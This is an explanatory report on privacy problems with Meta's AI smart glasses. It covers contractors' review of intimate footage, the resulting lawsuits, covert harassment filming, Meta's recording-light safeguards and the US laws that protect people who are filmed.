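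The senators' claim that Meta trains on images does not cover everything the camera takes. Meta denies training on gallery captures, and nothing in its policy contradicts that denial for pictures that stay on the wearer's phone. By the time the senators wrote, wearers could also stop new images from being stored, but the senators' point about bystanders still holds because a bystander can't change the setting.

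### Opting in or opting out

Meta has reasonable grounds for wanting real recordings. Reviewers can check whether the glasses played the next song or took a photo when the wearer asked, and the voice notice stresses that reviewers help most with speech that machines are likely to misinterpret. Recordings from many people also help the assistant understand different accents and dialects. In the EU, Meta began using people's interactions with Meta AI for training on 27 May 2026. The Sunglass Hut FAQ gives a similar reason for this, saying that a model should reflect the languages, geography and culture of the people who use it.

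The same reasoning applies to pictures. Staged photographs of tidy kitchens would not prepare an assistant to read a crumpled medicine label in bad light, and blind wearers would suffer most from its errors. Meta could add that few people change settings, so if it had to ask permission first, it would get fewer recordings, perhaps mostly from enthusiasts whose homes and voices don't represent everyone's.

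This is a good argument for collecting some real pictures, but a weaker one for collecting them by default. If 1% of the roughly seven million people who bought the glasses in 2025 agreed to share their pictures, Meta would have about 70,000 volunteers from that year alone. It could pay people from groups missing among the volunteers, including blind wearers, to take part, and ask them to avoid filming others.

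Meta requires the wearer to opt in before it uses what it calls Additional Data, such as analytics about how people use the glasses, to develop new features. Yet it apparently stores pictures of strangers for the same purpose unless the wearer objects. The pictures are more sensitive, so it would make more sense to require an opt-in for them and let wearers opt out of the analytics.

Opting out also requires wearers to learn that the setting exists and understand what it does. Parvez (2026), in *4 Ray-Ban Meta privacy settings you should change before wearing them*, advises owners to turn off cloud storage and the AI-training features to protect themselves and others. People who read such articles will do so, but the café worker's privacy depends on all the customers who don't read them.

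Requiring wearers to opt in would not give the worker a say either, because the wearer would still be the one agreeing. Meta would keep pictures of far fewer strangers, but those strangers would not have consented. To protect them too, Meta would have to discard pictures of bystanders even when the wearer has opted in. The assistant can evidently work without keeping those pictures, since it still answers questions about what the wearer sees when storage is off.

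## What did reviewers see, and what do the lawsuits claim?

Most public knowledge of what contractors see comes from one newspaper investigation. The Swedish dailies Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten produced it with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya. They published it on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. Five days later, lawyers filed the first American lawsuit against Meta, drawing heavily on the investigation.

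### What the workers described

Sama, the contractor, is a data-labelling company based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi. The journalists interviewed more than 30 of its employees, including several who annotated video, images or speech for Meta's AI. Some interviewees had worked on projects other than the glasses, so the first-hand evidence comes from a smaller group. But more than one worker described intimate footage, so it is unlikely that a single aggrieved employee invented the story.

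The annotators labelled, described and categorised what appeared in images and videos, using tags such as "cars", "lamps" and "people". "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said. According to The Decoder, several annotators told the journalists about clips of people walking out of the bathroom naked, changing clothes or having sex while the glasses were running. They also saw bank cards and private text messages.

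One worker described a clip in which a man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room. His wife then came in and changed her clothes in front of the camera. Nothing in the story suggests that either of them knew about the recording. Another worker, quoted by Fortune, thought this was typical: "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." The worker was guessing, because annotators can't see what the wearer intended. Some couples do film themselves on purpose, though few of them would want a contractor to watch.

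It isn't obvious how the bedroom clip could have reached Nairobi, because by Meta's account reviewers do not see gallery captures and an ordinary AI query sends only a still photo. UploadVR's explanation is that, since an update, the assistant takes a picture whenever a question seems to need one, even if the wearer doesn't say "look and" first. Glasses that mistakenly detected "Hey Meta" therefore became much more likely to take a picture nobody had asked for. Live AI can also send video clips. A live session that the man forgot to end would best fit the bedroom story, though that is only an inference from how the assistant works.

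The best fix depends on how the intimate images are captured. If most come from false activations, Meta could discard any picture that doesn't follow a clear request. If most come from sessions that wearers start and forget, Meta could end a session automatically when the wearer takes the glasses off.

Meta's software is supposed to blur faces before annotators open an image, but the workers said that it did not do so reliably and that they could still see some faces. Such software has to find a face before it can blur it, and it tends to do worse in dim light or when a face is turned away or partly hidden. These conditions are common in footage from a head-worn camera inside a home. Even perfect face blurring would leave naked bodies and the names on bank cards visible to annotators.

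The journalists did not gain access to the annotators' material, so the evidence for each scene is a worker's account. Kanchwala (2026) notes that Meta acknowledged human review but did not directly address the claim that such footage reached annotators. Meta would have had good reason to deny the claim if it could do so truthfully, though lawyers often advise clients to say as little as possible.

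Accounts differ on whether the wearers had agreed to share their footage. Fortune attributes the footage to users who opted in to sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reports that wearers could not turn the processing off. Meta's policy fits The Decoder's account better. Meta did not add a setting to opt out of image storage until September, about seven months after the investigation.

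### The end of Sama's contract

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama issued redundancy notices on 16 April to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the cancelled contract. Sama said it was following Kenyan labour law. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, the workers had six days' notice.

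Meta explained the cancellation by saying that Sama "don't meet our standards", which Sama rejected. The Africa Tech Workers Movement, an association that speaks for workers in the industry, alleged that the cancellation was retaliation for talking to the press.

The timing fits either explanation. Meta may have learned from a newspaper that Sama handled footage carelessly or broke confidentiality, which would also explain why it acted within weeks. Telling the two apart would require knowing which standards Sama failed to meet and whether Meta had complained about them before February. Whatever the motive, most of those who lost their jobs had not spoken to the journalists, and annotators at other contractors now have a reason to keep quiet. That matters to bystanders, who can learn about human review only from the people who do it.

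The cancellation did not end human review. Meta can give the same work to another contractor, and in September it still offered wearers a setting to keep reviewers from seeing their images.

### The first lawsuits

Clarkson Law Firm, a California practice, filed the first suit on 4 March in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It is a proposed class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must approve, or "certify", the class before the case can proceed that way. The original plaintiffs were Gina Bartone of New Jersey, who bought her glasses on Meta's website, and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles County, who bought his at Sunglass Hut. The defendants are Meta and Luxottica of America, a subsidiary of EssilorLuxottica.

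Other firms followed within weeks. Truth in Advertising's *Discounts at LensCrafters*, which also tracks suits against other parts of EssilorLuxottica's business, lists eight cases about the glasses from March, all in the same court. Two of them also name Sama as a defendant, one of which is Lowey Dannenberg's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), on behalf of Aimee Stearns and Eric Yepez. Making Sama a defendant lets the plaintiffs demand documents from it, which may include records of what its annotators opened.

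By 26 March the Clarkson case had 19 named plaintiffs and was before Judge Edward Chen. Clarkson Law Firm's 180-page *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) divides the people it represents into purchasers and users.

The purchasers' case is about Meta's advertising. Its privacy page for the glasses carried the headline "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and the lawyers argue that no reasonable buyer would take this to mean that strangers abroad might watch their most intimate moments. They say that buyers would have paid less had they known. The legal claims include deceptive advertising, breach of warranty and negligent misrepresentation. A purchaser doesn't have to prove that anyone looked at their pictures, only that Meta's promise was misleading and affected what they paid. Even a small effect on the price could add up to a large sum, since an extra $10 on each of a million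 pairs would come to $10 million.

For the users, the lawyers claim that Meta intercepted private moments and communications and passed them to contractors without consent, which they call an invasion of privacy. They want damages, the return of money, and court orders against Meta for both groups. Refunds would go to people who bought the glasses, but an order to change how Meta handles the images could also help bystanders.

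The complaint mixes established facts with workers' accounts and the lawyers' own allegations. The table separates them.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors review and label material from the assistant | Documented | Meta acknowledges it |
| Sama annotated data for Meta | Documented | Both companies spoke publicly about the contract |
| Annotators saw nudity, sex and bank cards | Reported by workers | Interviews; the journalists had no access to the footage |
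| Blurring left some faces visible | Reported by workers | The same interviews |
| People who raised concerns about the work lost their jobs | Reported by workers | The Swedish investigation; this predates the April redundancies |
| Annotators received private recordings from Bartone's glasses | Alleged | "On information and belief" |
| Meta has known since 2021 that human review would expose intimate content | Alleged | The lawyers say that the industry knew the risk |
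| Every photo and video goes to Meta's servers and is used for training | Alleged | Meta denies this for gallery captures |

American lawyers use the phrase "on information and belief" for something their client believes but does not know first-hand. Bartone has not seen a file from her glasses on a Sama screen, and she probably had no way to. If the case reaches discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence, the lawyers can demand Meta's records.

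The last claim in the table is the complaint's weakest. Clarkson Law Firm says the glasses send what the wearer sees to Meta for storage and training, whether the wearer presses the shutter or asks the assistant a question. If Meta's account of gallery captures is true, this is wrong for a large share of what people record. The lawyers don't need the broader claim, since the workers' stories are serious enough even if they concern only the assistant.

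The plaintiffs also try to put a price on what they lost. Neon, an app that collects phone calls for AI developers, pays its users 30 cents a minute for calls with other members. This shows that companies will pay for recordings of ordinary life, but it is a poor measure of the injury to the woman in the bedroom, who would probably not have sold the clip at any price.

### Adding the bystanders

The March complaint had no class for people who had never owned or used the glasses. On 31 August the lawyers filed another amended complaint against Meta and Luxottica of America (MLex, *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed*, 2026). Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers had joined the case by then and that it now included claims on behalf of bystanders. Ryan Clarkson, the firm's founder, told Hong that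 his lawyers had heard from many people who did not use the glasses but had been confronted with someone filming them. The suit puts the number of affected bystanders in the "millions", according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (2026). That is plausible as a count of people the glasses have filmed, but nobody outside Meta can say how many of them a reviewer has seen.

The lawyers argue that people who agree to be filmed have not agreed to storage, review abroad and AI training. That argument depends on what their consent covers. Someone at a party who tells the wearer that filming is fine can foresee that the wearer will have a video and may show it to friends, but not that a worker in another country may inspect it, unless somebody tells them.

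Meta could reply that people who agree to be photographed today know that the picture will probably end up on a company's server, where software will sort it and perhaps recognise what it shows. Many people probably do accept this. The reply is weaker for human review, which is not a normal part of being photographed. It also assumes that the bystander knew about the picture, which is unlikely with an AI query.

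The lawyers probably had a procedural reason to address bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be recorded, though these must be a small minority. In this type of class action, the issues members share must outweigh those that differ from person to person. Meta could argue that the court would have to ask every bystander whether they saw the glasses and what they said. But if no bystander could have consented to storage and review, because Meta informed none of them, those differences don't matter and the court can decide the question of consent for the whole class.

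Barnes & Thornburg ask whose privacy Meta's "designed for privacy" marketing was meant to protect. Meta advertised the glasses as "Built for your privacy and others' too", presenting bystanders' privacy as part of the product. That makes it harder for the company to argue that protecting strangers' privacy is the wearer's responsibility alone. But bystanders bought nothing and probably never read the advertisement, so they cannot simply make the same claim as purchasers. They need a law that protects people from the recording itself or from its later use.

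In October, *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, a Law360 article by lawyers from Barnes & Thornburg, described the case as a consolidated suit, meaning the court is handling related cases together. The bystander class was still only proposed then. The court does not appear to have ruled since on whether Meta broke the law.

### The suits of September and October

More than 70 people sued Meta in September, claiming that workers had seen intimate and sensitive images of them, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026). The plaintiffs had bought the glasses and say their own pairs recorded them. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) also describes the people suing that month as users. Their position is therefore closer to Bartone's than to a stranger's in the street, and Meta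 can point to the terms they accepted.

*New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint from the same month, possibly in the same case. The complaint combines wiretap claims, which concern intercepted communications, with claims that the glasses are a defective product. The defect claims could have a larger effect than false advertising claims, because Meta could fix a misleading advertisement by rewriting it but might have to change how the glasses work if a court found their design defective. Sellers, who writes for an insurance publication, notes that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI, so companies may have to pay more of the cost of such cases themselves.

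In an October suit, a wearer alleges that his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words, Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports. He too sued in a California federal court and hopes to represent a class. The facts should be easier to establish than in the cases about images because a wearer can look for unwanted recordings in the app's voice activity log, though the log would not show whether a reviewer had listened to them.

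### How Meta may defend itself

A Meta spokesperson told Hong, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them." The company has several defences, which work much better against some plaintiffs than others.

Meta can answer wearers' claims by saying that it disclosed the practice. Its policy allows it to use pictures from the assistant to improve its models, and its voice notice mentions trained reviewers. The plaintiffs reply that they relied on the prominent promise and noticed nothing that contradicted it. The timing helps them, because Canu saw the marketing before he paid at Sunglass Hut, whereas wearers accept Meta's terms later, during setup. He could have returned the glasses, but he would have known to do so only if he had read the terms closely and understood that "improve" might involve a person looking at his pictures. Clarkson Law Firm adds that anyone who refused to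 share images with Meta was left with frames costing $299 to $799 and none of the "smart" functions. That is an exaggeration, because the glasses still take photos and play music without the visual assistant, but refusing did mean giving up a feature that Meta advertised.

Meta can also argue that "designed for privacy" is too vague to be false. American courts often treat general praise of a product as puffery, which no sensible buyer takes as a statement of fact. The recording light and deletion controls also give the slogan some basis. Meta's promise to take steps such as removing identifying information is riskier for the company because it is more specific. Read literally, the promise is only to try, so Meta could keep it even if the blurring sometimes fails. But an ordinary buyer would probably expect the blurring to work nearly all the time. Discovery could produce Meta's own error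 rates, which would do much to settle whether the promise was misleading.

A third defence is that the plaintiffs cannot show that anything happened to them. Lia and Petkis (2026) describe a wiretapping suit that failed on three grounds: the plaintiff lacked standing (a real injury that entitles a person to sue), the defendant established consent, and the court rejected the class allegations. *Meta, Food Banks Beat Pixel Privacy Suit For Now* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Meta won on a related point in April, when a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action against Meta and several food banks because visitors to food-assistance websites had failed to show a violation of their privacy rights. A picture of someone undressing is more plainly private than a visit to a website, so the glasses plaintiffs should find it easier to explain why exposure would harm them, but they still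 have to show that they were harmed themselves.

How hard it is to show that a reviewer saw someone's footage depends on how often the glasses captured it. Suppose Meta sent a random one in every thousand AI queries to a reviewer. A wearer who asked ten questions a day about what they saw would make 3,650 queries in a year, with about a 97 percent chance that a reviewer saw at least one. For a bystander who appeared in a single query, the chance would be 0.1 percent. The real rate may be very different, but heavy users would be much more likely than such bystanders to have had footage reviewed over a wide range of rates. A court could reasonably infer that reviewers had seen something from a heavy user's glasses, most likely something ordinary such as a menu or a plant, but it would have almost no basis for inferring that they had seen a particular bystander.

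Bystanders therefore have a stronger argument on consent, but would find it harder to prove they were filmed. Meta never asked them to agree to anything, so its terms are of little use against them, but they have no account, no log and usually no memory of being filmed. Partners and others who live with a wearer have a stronger case than passers-by because they are filmed far more often and in more private settings. The woman filmed in the bedroom would have a strong case if she knew the clip existed.

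## How are the glasses used to film people without consent, and do Meta's safeguards stop it?

The people in the clips that annotators in Nairobi described will probably never learn that anyone saw them. Covert filming leaves more evidence because the wearer often posts the video. The person filmed may hear about it from a friend or a stranger, and journalists and researchers can watch it.

### What wearers have filmed

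404 Media's *Meta's Ray-Ban Glasses Users Film and Harass Massage Parlor Workers*, an October 2025 investigation that the senators cite, describes videos on Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. Men wearing the glasses walk into massage parlours across the United States and ask the workers for sex. Some of the women laugh or dismiss them, and others don't seem to understand. In a few videos they discuss particular acts and prices. The women do not appear to know that the men are filming or that millions of people will watch. Some videos show the sign outside, so a viewer could easily find the business, which exposes the workers to the police and to violent men. As an example of the danger, 404 Media cites the man who shot eight people dead at massage parlours in 2021.

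In January 2026 the BBC reported on a woman whose phone number appeared with a video that a wearer had posted of her. Callers harassed her for weeks, and men came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*. Gizmodo's *Extortion Using Smart Glasses Is a Thing Now* describes another case from the BBC, in which a man filmed a woman shopping in London and the video drew tens of thousands of views. When she wanted it removed, she was told to pay. Like these two women, the woman who told CBS News in August that she had no say was approached by a stranger in an ordinary place.

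Other cases happen in private. In January 2026 a British man pleaded guilty to voyeurism and was fined £800 after using smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her explicit consent, according to The Independent. The same article quotes an influencer who felt sick for weeks at the thought that someone might have filmed her during an intimate treatment. She did not know whether the camera had been on.

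Some people film covertly for reasons other than harassment. CJR, an American magazine about journalism, describes political influencers who use the glasses as hidden cameras for what they present as news reporting. Some of the people they film object strongly, but secret filming can also expose wrongdoing by officials or employers, and a safeguard that blocked all secret filming would prevent such exposure too.

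### The study of pickup artists

The best systematic evidence comes from "Harm Through the '#RizzCam'" ("rizz" is slang for charm), a preprint that Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston at the University of Sydney posted in August 2026. They studied male pickup artists who post online videos of their attempts to get a phone number or a date from women they don't know.

The researchers searched Instagram for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use, and collected 350 videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. Each showed someone approaching a woman in a public or semi-public place, with no sign that she had invited it. University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks for women, researchers find* (2026) reports that, in a subset of videos filmed covertly from the man's point of view, the researchers classified about 60 percent of the interactions as potential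 harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away. It also reports that in about 43 percent of the videos analysed, the women faced abusive comments online, some of which revealed personal details.

The 60 percent figure applies only to the covertly filmed videos among the 350, and the University of Sydney does not say how many there were. The figure also does not measure how much of what people film with the glasses is harassment.

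The researchers also found that harassment tended to be more severe when the filming was more covert. One possible explanation is that hiding the camera makes harassment easier, because if the woman could see it, she would leave sooner or the man would behave better. Another is that men who already intend to harass women prefer a hidden camera. If the second explanation is mostly right, better recording lights would prevent some of the videos but a smaller share of the harassment.

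The researchers included clips that looked staged or scripted, because they often could not tell a performance from a real encounter, and they argued that staged clips help make the behaviour seem normal. That makes sense for studying what Instagram's audience sees, but it means some of the 350 women may have been actors. The researchers also had to judge consent and discomfort from the video alone, so they could have mistaken nervous laughter for enjoyment, or enjoyment for discomfort.

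The comments prolong the encounter. Pickup artists left them open on 93.3 percent of the posts, 404 Media reports, and commenters often blamed the woman for being rude. Milica Stilinovic, a researcher on the Sydney team, also sees a danger in the pickup artists' habit of asking for a social media handle, which seems less pushy than asking for a phone number. A woman can block one man's calls, but thousands of viewers can use her handle to find her name and location.

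### How common is it?

This evidence doesn't show what share of wearers film people covertly. The journalists looked for bad cases, and the Sydney researchers searched hashtags where such cases are common. A search for "rizz" will mostly turn up pickup artists, so we can't infer much from it about the average wearer.

The evidence also excludes recordings that wearers keep or send privately. As the British voyeurism case suggests, the most intimate footage may never appear under a public hashtag. Counting Instagram videos could therefore greatly underestimate covert filming, even though the share of Instagram's glasses videos that the researchers found objectionable is far too high to apply to wearers in general.

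Meta cannot answer the senators by pointing out that nearly all its customers behave well, because a small share of wearers could still secretly film a great many people. If one in 10,000 of the seven million pairs sold in 2025 belonged to a man who secretly filmed five women a week, those 700 men would film about 180,000 women in a year, counting a woman twice if two men filmed her. The one in 10,000 and the five women a week are invented for illustration. Sales are also growing. *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that companies shipped about 2.25 million pairs of smart glasses without a display in the first quarter of 2026, up 167 percent on a year earlier, and that Meta had 69.2 percent of the market.

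### What Meta knew before the launch

The senators' claim about 2021 probably comes from Meta's first annual human rights report, published in July 2022. In a one-page summary, Meta (2022) says it analyzed Ray-Ban Stories internally before they went on sale and identified three main risks: the informed consent of bystanders, the safety of wearers, and the effect on vulnerable groups "like women and children, human rights defenders, or minority groups".

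This confirms the factual part of the senators' charge almost word for word. Meta identified bystanders' consent as a problem and women as a group at risk, and the people filmed in nearly all the reported cases are women. The analysis also covered future privacy risks "from visual search to the cloud storage of data". Meta had therefore considered both main parts of an AI query more than two years before it began offering the feature, although the summary doesn't mention human review or AI training.

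The analysis found benefits too, including help for people with disabilities and the chance to record human rights abuses. It recommended more research with vulnerable bystanders, such as homeless people, and focus groups in the places where people would use the glasses. It also recommended that Meta explore four measures to protect bystanders:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a do-not-disturb function
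- other signals for bystanders
- an option to label content from the glasses when the wearer shares it

Meta did not state which of these it adopted. The summary under the heading "Recommendations and Meta's Response" contains only the recommendations. By contrast, for its plan to extend end-to-end encryption, Meta hired an outside organisation, which spent about two years on a full human rights impact assessment. Meta published that assessment and said it would implement 34 of the 45 recommendations, partly implement four, study six further and take no further action on one.

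The senators asked whether Meta carried out *detailed* due diligence. Meta did some before the launch, but by its own description it was not the detailed kind that it commissions for "ground-breaking new products". It put the glasses in a different category, "due diligence exercises", which it describes as rapid and which usually take weeks or months.

The public learned of the analysis ten months after the glasses went on sale. *A Closer Look*, Meta's announcement of the report (Sissons and Levine, 2022), listed the analysis among the material that the company was disclosing for the first time. Critics immediately noticed that the remedies fell short of the risks. PetaPixel's *Meta Admits Smart Glasses Put Privacy at Risk, Offers No Solutions* (2022) quotes Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, who wondered whether anyone could obtain informed consent from bystanders with a camera built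 to look like glasses. The headline is a little unfair, since Meta did list possible solutions. But the company had promised only to explore them, and a label on footage from the glasses would clearly have helped in finding the pickup videos that spread on Instagram years later.

### The recording light

Meta's main safeguard since 2021 has been a recording light. On newer pairs, the light stays off for most AI queries, but it should stay on throughout the filming of covert videos like those on Instagram, which are gallery captures or livestreams.

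According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, critics doubt that the feature works because some people don't know what the light means, some can't see it well in daylight, and some owners have disabled it. A person standing beside or behind the wearer may also not see it. Mozilla Foundation's *Ray-Ban Facebook Stories* reports that privacy regulators already doubted that the light was enough on the first model.

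Neither Meta nor outside researchers appear to have published a test of how many people notice the light, even though it is a safeguard on millions of cameras. The closest thing to evidence is an informal observation in 404 Media's *What’s the Difference Between AI Glasses and an iPhone?*. A reporter who had watched dozens of harassment videos writes that the people in them rarely mention being recorded. This is consistent with people not noticing the light, but it is weak evidence. Men may not post the videos in which a woman spots the camera and walks off, and a frightened woman may notice it and say nothing.

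Besides failing to warn some people who are being filmed, the LED does not reassure bystanders who assume the glasses are always recording, even when it is off. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a research paper on the conflicting interests of wearers and bystanders, cites earlier work in which bystanders made this assumption because wearers can start recording with a subtle gesture or a spoken command.

Around the end of August 2026, Meta began a campaign on social media and billboards to teach people what the light means. This could help people recognize the light, but it can't make the LED easier to see in sunshine. It also relies on bystanders to watch for the light, and someone who sees and understands it has been warned but hasn't necessarily consented to being filmed.

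Meta has rejected a shutter sound, arguing that one loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical. That argument is convincing for a photo taken across a street, but less so for a pickup video, because the woman is close enough to talk to the wearer and the glasses already have open speakers. A sound would annoy people at a concert or a funeral, but it would also warn blind bystanders, who can't see the LED. Meta raised this problem in its 2021 analysis, asking whether people with visual impairments could see "it", presumably the light.

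Future products could make the light even less informative. In July the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask about what happened. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, executives had discussed leaving the LED off for these features, although the plans could change and neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw footage. If the LED stays off, people who learned from the billboard campaign to look for a light would not see one when the glasses photographed them.

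### Shutting off the camera

Meta's glasses have an LED that lights up during recording. To keep wearers from hiding it, Meta has long prevented the glasses from starting to record when something covers the LED. Some owners got around this by damaging the light, and others paid someone to do it. In July 2026 Meta released an update that also shuts off the camera when the glasses detect that someone has tampered with the LED or destroyed it.

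Reports differ on which models the July update covers. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes an update to the "second-generation" glasses, and Nusca (2026), in *Which privacy rules do smart glasses need?*, uses the same term for the models that shut off when the light is blocked. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* lists all the Meta Ray-Ban and Oakley models as well as the new Meta Glasses. These accounts agree if "second-generation" means everything after Ray-Ban Stories. If it means only the later version of Ray-Ban Meta, the update did not cover the roughly two million pairs sold by February 2025. Either way, it seems to leave out Ray-Ban Stories.

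Within weeks Meta had to close another gap. The glasses had been checking for a covered light only at the start of a recording, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). An update in late August made them keep checking until the recording ends. It is hard to see why this took so long, since covering the light partway through a video is a simple trick that a tester looking for ways to film secretly would probably have tried early on.

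*Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Meta's updates had disabled the cameras of thousands of wearers by 1 September. Alex Himel, Meta's head of wearables, estimated that people had tampered with less than 0.1% of all the glasses sold, which is fewer than 9,000 pairs on sales of about nine million. Himel called the contest with these owners "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end. Meta's terms forbid tampering, and PPC Land reports that the company removes advertisements for tampering services, bans accounts that promote them and takes legal action against sellers.

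Himel's estimate is a poor measure of how many wearers film covertly, because it depends on what the glasses can detect and leaves out everyone who films without tampering with the light. The shut-off can make the light harder to defeat, but a man can still film a woman secretly with the LED blinking as Meta intended if she doesn't notice it in bright sun or has never heard of the glasses.

### Instagram's ban on harassment videos

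Instagram gives pickup artists an audience, and sometimes an income, so removing their videos could reduce the incentive to film. In July 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the platform would take down content "taking advantage of people and harassing them", and gave pickup-line videos as an example. Meta also disabled some of the accounts that posted such videos. Fortune reports that these accounts had gained millions of followers.

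Reeves (2026) reports on the news site VR.org that Meta says it removed thousands of pieces of content over the following weeks. Meta also blocked hashtags such as "rizz" and "cold approach", through which most viewers found the videos. But about four weeks after Mosseri's announcement, Business Insider reporters still found dozens of harassment videos made with smart glasses, and several came down only after the reporters pointed them out to Meta. Around the same time, 404 Media easily found pages of them, and Gizmodo published an article titled *Instagram Is Still Drowned in Creepy Smart Glasses Content*.

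Meta can remove thousands of videos and still miss dozens. People outside Meta don't know how many such videos are uploaded, so they can't say what share it catches. But the reporters did establish that Meta was missing videos that an outsider could find with an ordinary search.

The Sydney researchers say moderation systems can miss these videos because the systems look for obvious violations such as nudity, threats or explicit abuse. A video of a man who keeps talking to a woman after she has said no may contain no forbidden words or images, so it can pass for an ordinary conversation. A moderator has to notice her discomfort and guess whether she knew about the camera.

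The wording of the ban leaves another gap, because Mosseri objected to people who film others surreptitiously *and* harass them. A wearer who secretly films women on a beach and never speaks to them may not be harassing anyone in Instagram's sense, though many of the women would object just as strongly. The ban also doesn't apply to other platforms. Instagram removes a video only after the harm has begun, and by then viewers may have copied it or found the woman's workplace. Blocking hashtags also makes it harder to repeat the Sydney study and see whether the ban worked, because the researchers used those same hashtags to find videos.

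### Glasses without a camera

In September 2026 Meta introduced audio-only glasses, the only measure here that a wearer can't defeat, because they have no camera. They suit people who mainly want music and calls, and anyone who needs prescription lenses at a workplace that bans cameras. Several workplaces have banned camera glasses, according to Capelouto, and a British organiser of Comic-Con events did the same in July.

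The audio-only model, though, prevents covert filming only if people who would otherwise film covertly choose it. A man who wants to make pickup videos will buy the pair with the camera, which Meta still sells. Blind wearers can't switch without losing the visual assistant. The new model may reduce the number of cameras in circulation if some customers buy it instead of a camera model, but it does nothing about the cameras that people are misusing. It could also make bystanders less certain whether a pair has a camera, because the models look similar.

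### Is a phone any different?

When 404 Media asked Meta about the massage parlour videos, a spokesperson replied, "Curious, would this have been a story had they used the new iPhone?" The comparison is a serious argument. A phone can also film secretly, and it has no recording light to alert bystanders. By that measure, the glasses are better for bystanders, and it would be odd to condemn them for something that billions of phones already do.

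Critics reply that holding up a phone to film is itself a signal, which everybody recognises after almost two decades. The glasses don't need that gesture, which is largely the point of the product, as Mark Zuckerberg made clear in 2020 when he spoke of sharing something "without taking out your phone". Thorin Klosowski of EFF told Sataua that people can't tell whether the glasses are recording unless they are standing directly in front of the wearer.

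Constant wear adds to the problem. A phone spends most of the day in a pocket, but the glasses point at whoever the wearer is looking at, whether or not they are recording. A careful bystander would have to watch the wearer's face for the whole conversation.

Meta is right that banning the glasses would not end covert filming. A determined voyeur can hide a phone in a bag or buy a purpose-built spy camera. But this argument is weaker for pickup videos, which need a steady view of a woman's face while the man talks to her with his hands free. To get that shot with a phone, he would have to hold it between them, where she would see it. The glasses made these videos easy to film, and people watched them on Meta's own platform.

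Himel told Capelouto that people reacted similarly to earlier kinds of camera when those were new. People may learn to recognise the glasses, as they learned to recognise a raised phone. But they can infer from a raised phone that someone is probably filming, and from the glasses they could infer only that someone might be. They would also suspect wearers who have never filmed a stranger and people in ordinary Ray-Bans.

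## Which laws protect a person whom the glasses film?

American law treats filming a person, publishing the film and keeping it to train AI as separate acts, and someone may have good protection against one and almost none against another. For example, a customer wearing Meta's glasses might look toward a woman working at the counter of a clothes shop and ask the assistant what the jacket on the wall behind her is made of. The query would send Meta a picture that includes her face, and the microphones would also pick up her conversation with a colleague.

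### Filming her and recording her voice

No federal law generally forbids filming a stranger. The Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004 makes it a crime to photograph or film someone's private parts without consent where the person reasonably expects privacy, but it applies only on federal property and in a few similar places. Elsewhere people depend on state law. California's main voyeurism provision, section 647(j) of the Penal Code, forbids secretly filming people undressed in places such as bedrooms, bathrooms and changing rooms, and filming under or through their clothes. Consumer Reports (2026) cites this provision in a letter supporting new rules for the glasses.

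Most of these laws depend on whether the person had a *reasonable expectation of privacy*. Courts usually ask whether she expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. A customer behind a fitting room curtain easily passes this test, but the woman at the counter almost certainly fails it, because anyone who walks in can see her.

California's constitution also contains a right to privacy. In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), the state's supreme court held that this right binds private organisations as well as the government, but that a violation requires a serious invasion of privacy. One picture taken across a shop counter would hardly qualify, though a contractor watching footage of someone undressing at home might.

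The rules for sound are stricter. The federal Wiretap Act lets one participant record a conversation without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or some other legal wrong. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, so a video can be legal there even if its audio is not. A first violation of the consent rule can bring a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment or both, according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026).

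The customer with the glasses is not part of the conversation between the worker and her colleague, so his consent isn't enough even under the federal rule. But both laws protect only speech that people can reasonably expect to keep private. Two people talking at a counter within earshot of customers probably can't expect that, though they would have a better case if they were talking in the stockroom.

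Louisiana enacted a law this year that requires people using smart glasses, with some exceptions, to tell anyone they are talking to directly when they record or transcribe that person, according to *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026). Under that law, the worker might be entitled to a warning if the customer recorded her while asking about the jacket, but apparently not if the glasses only picked up her conversation with the colleague.

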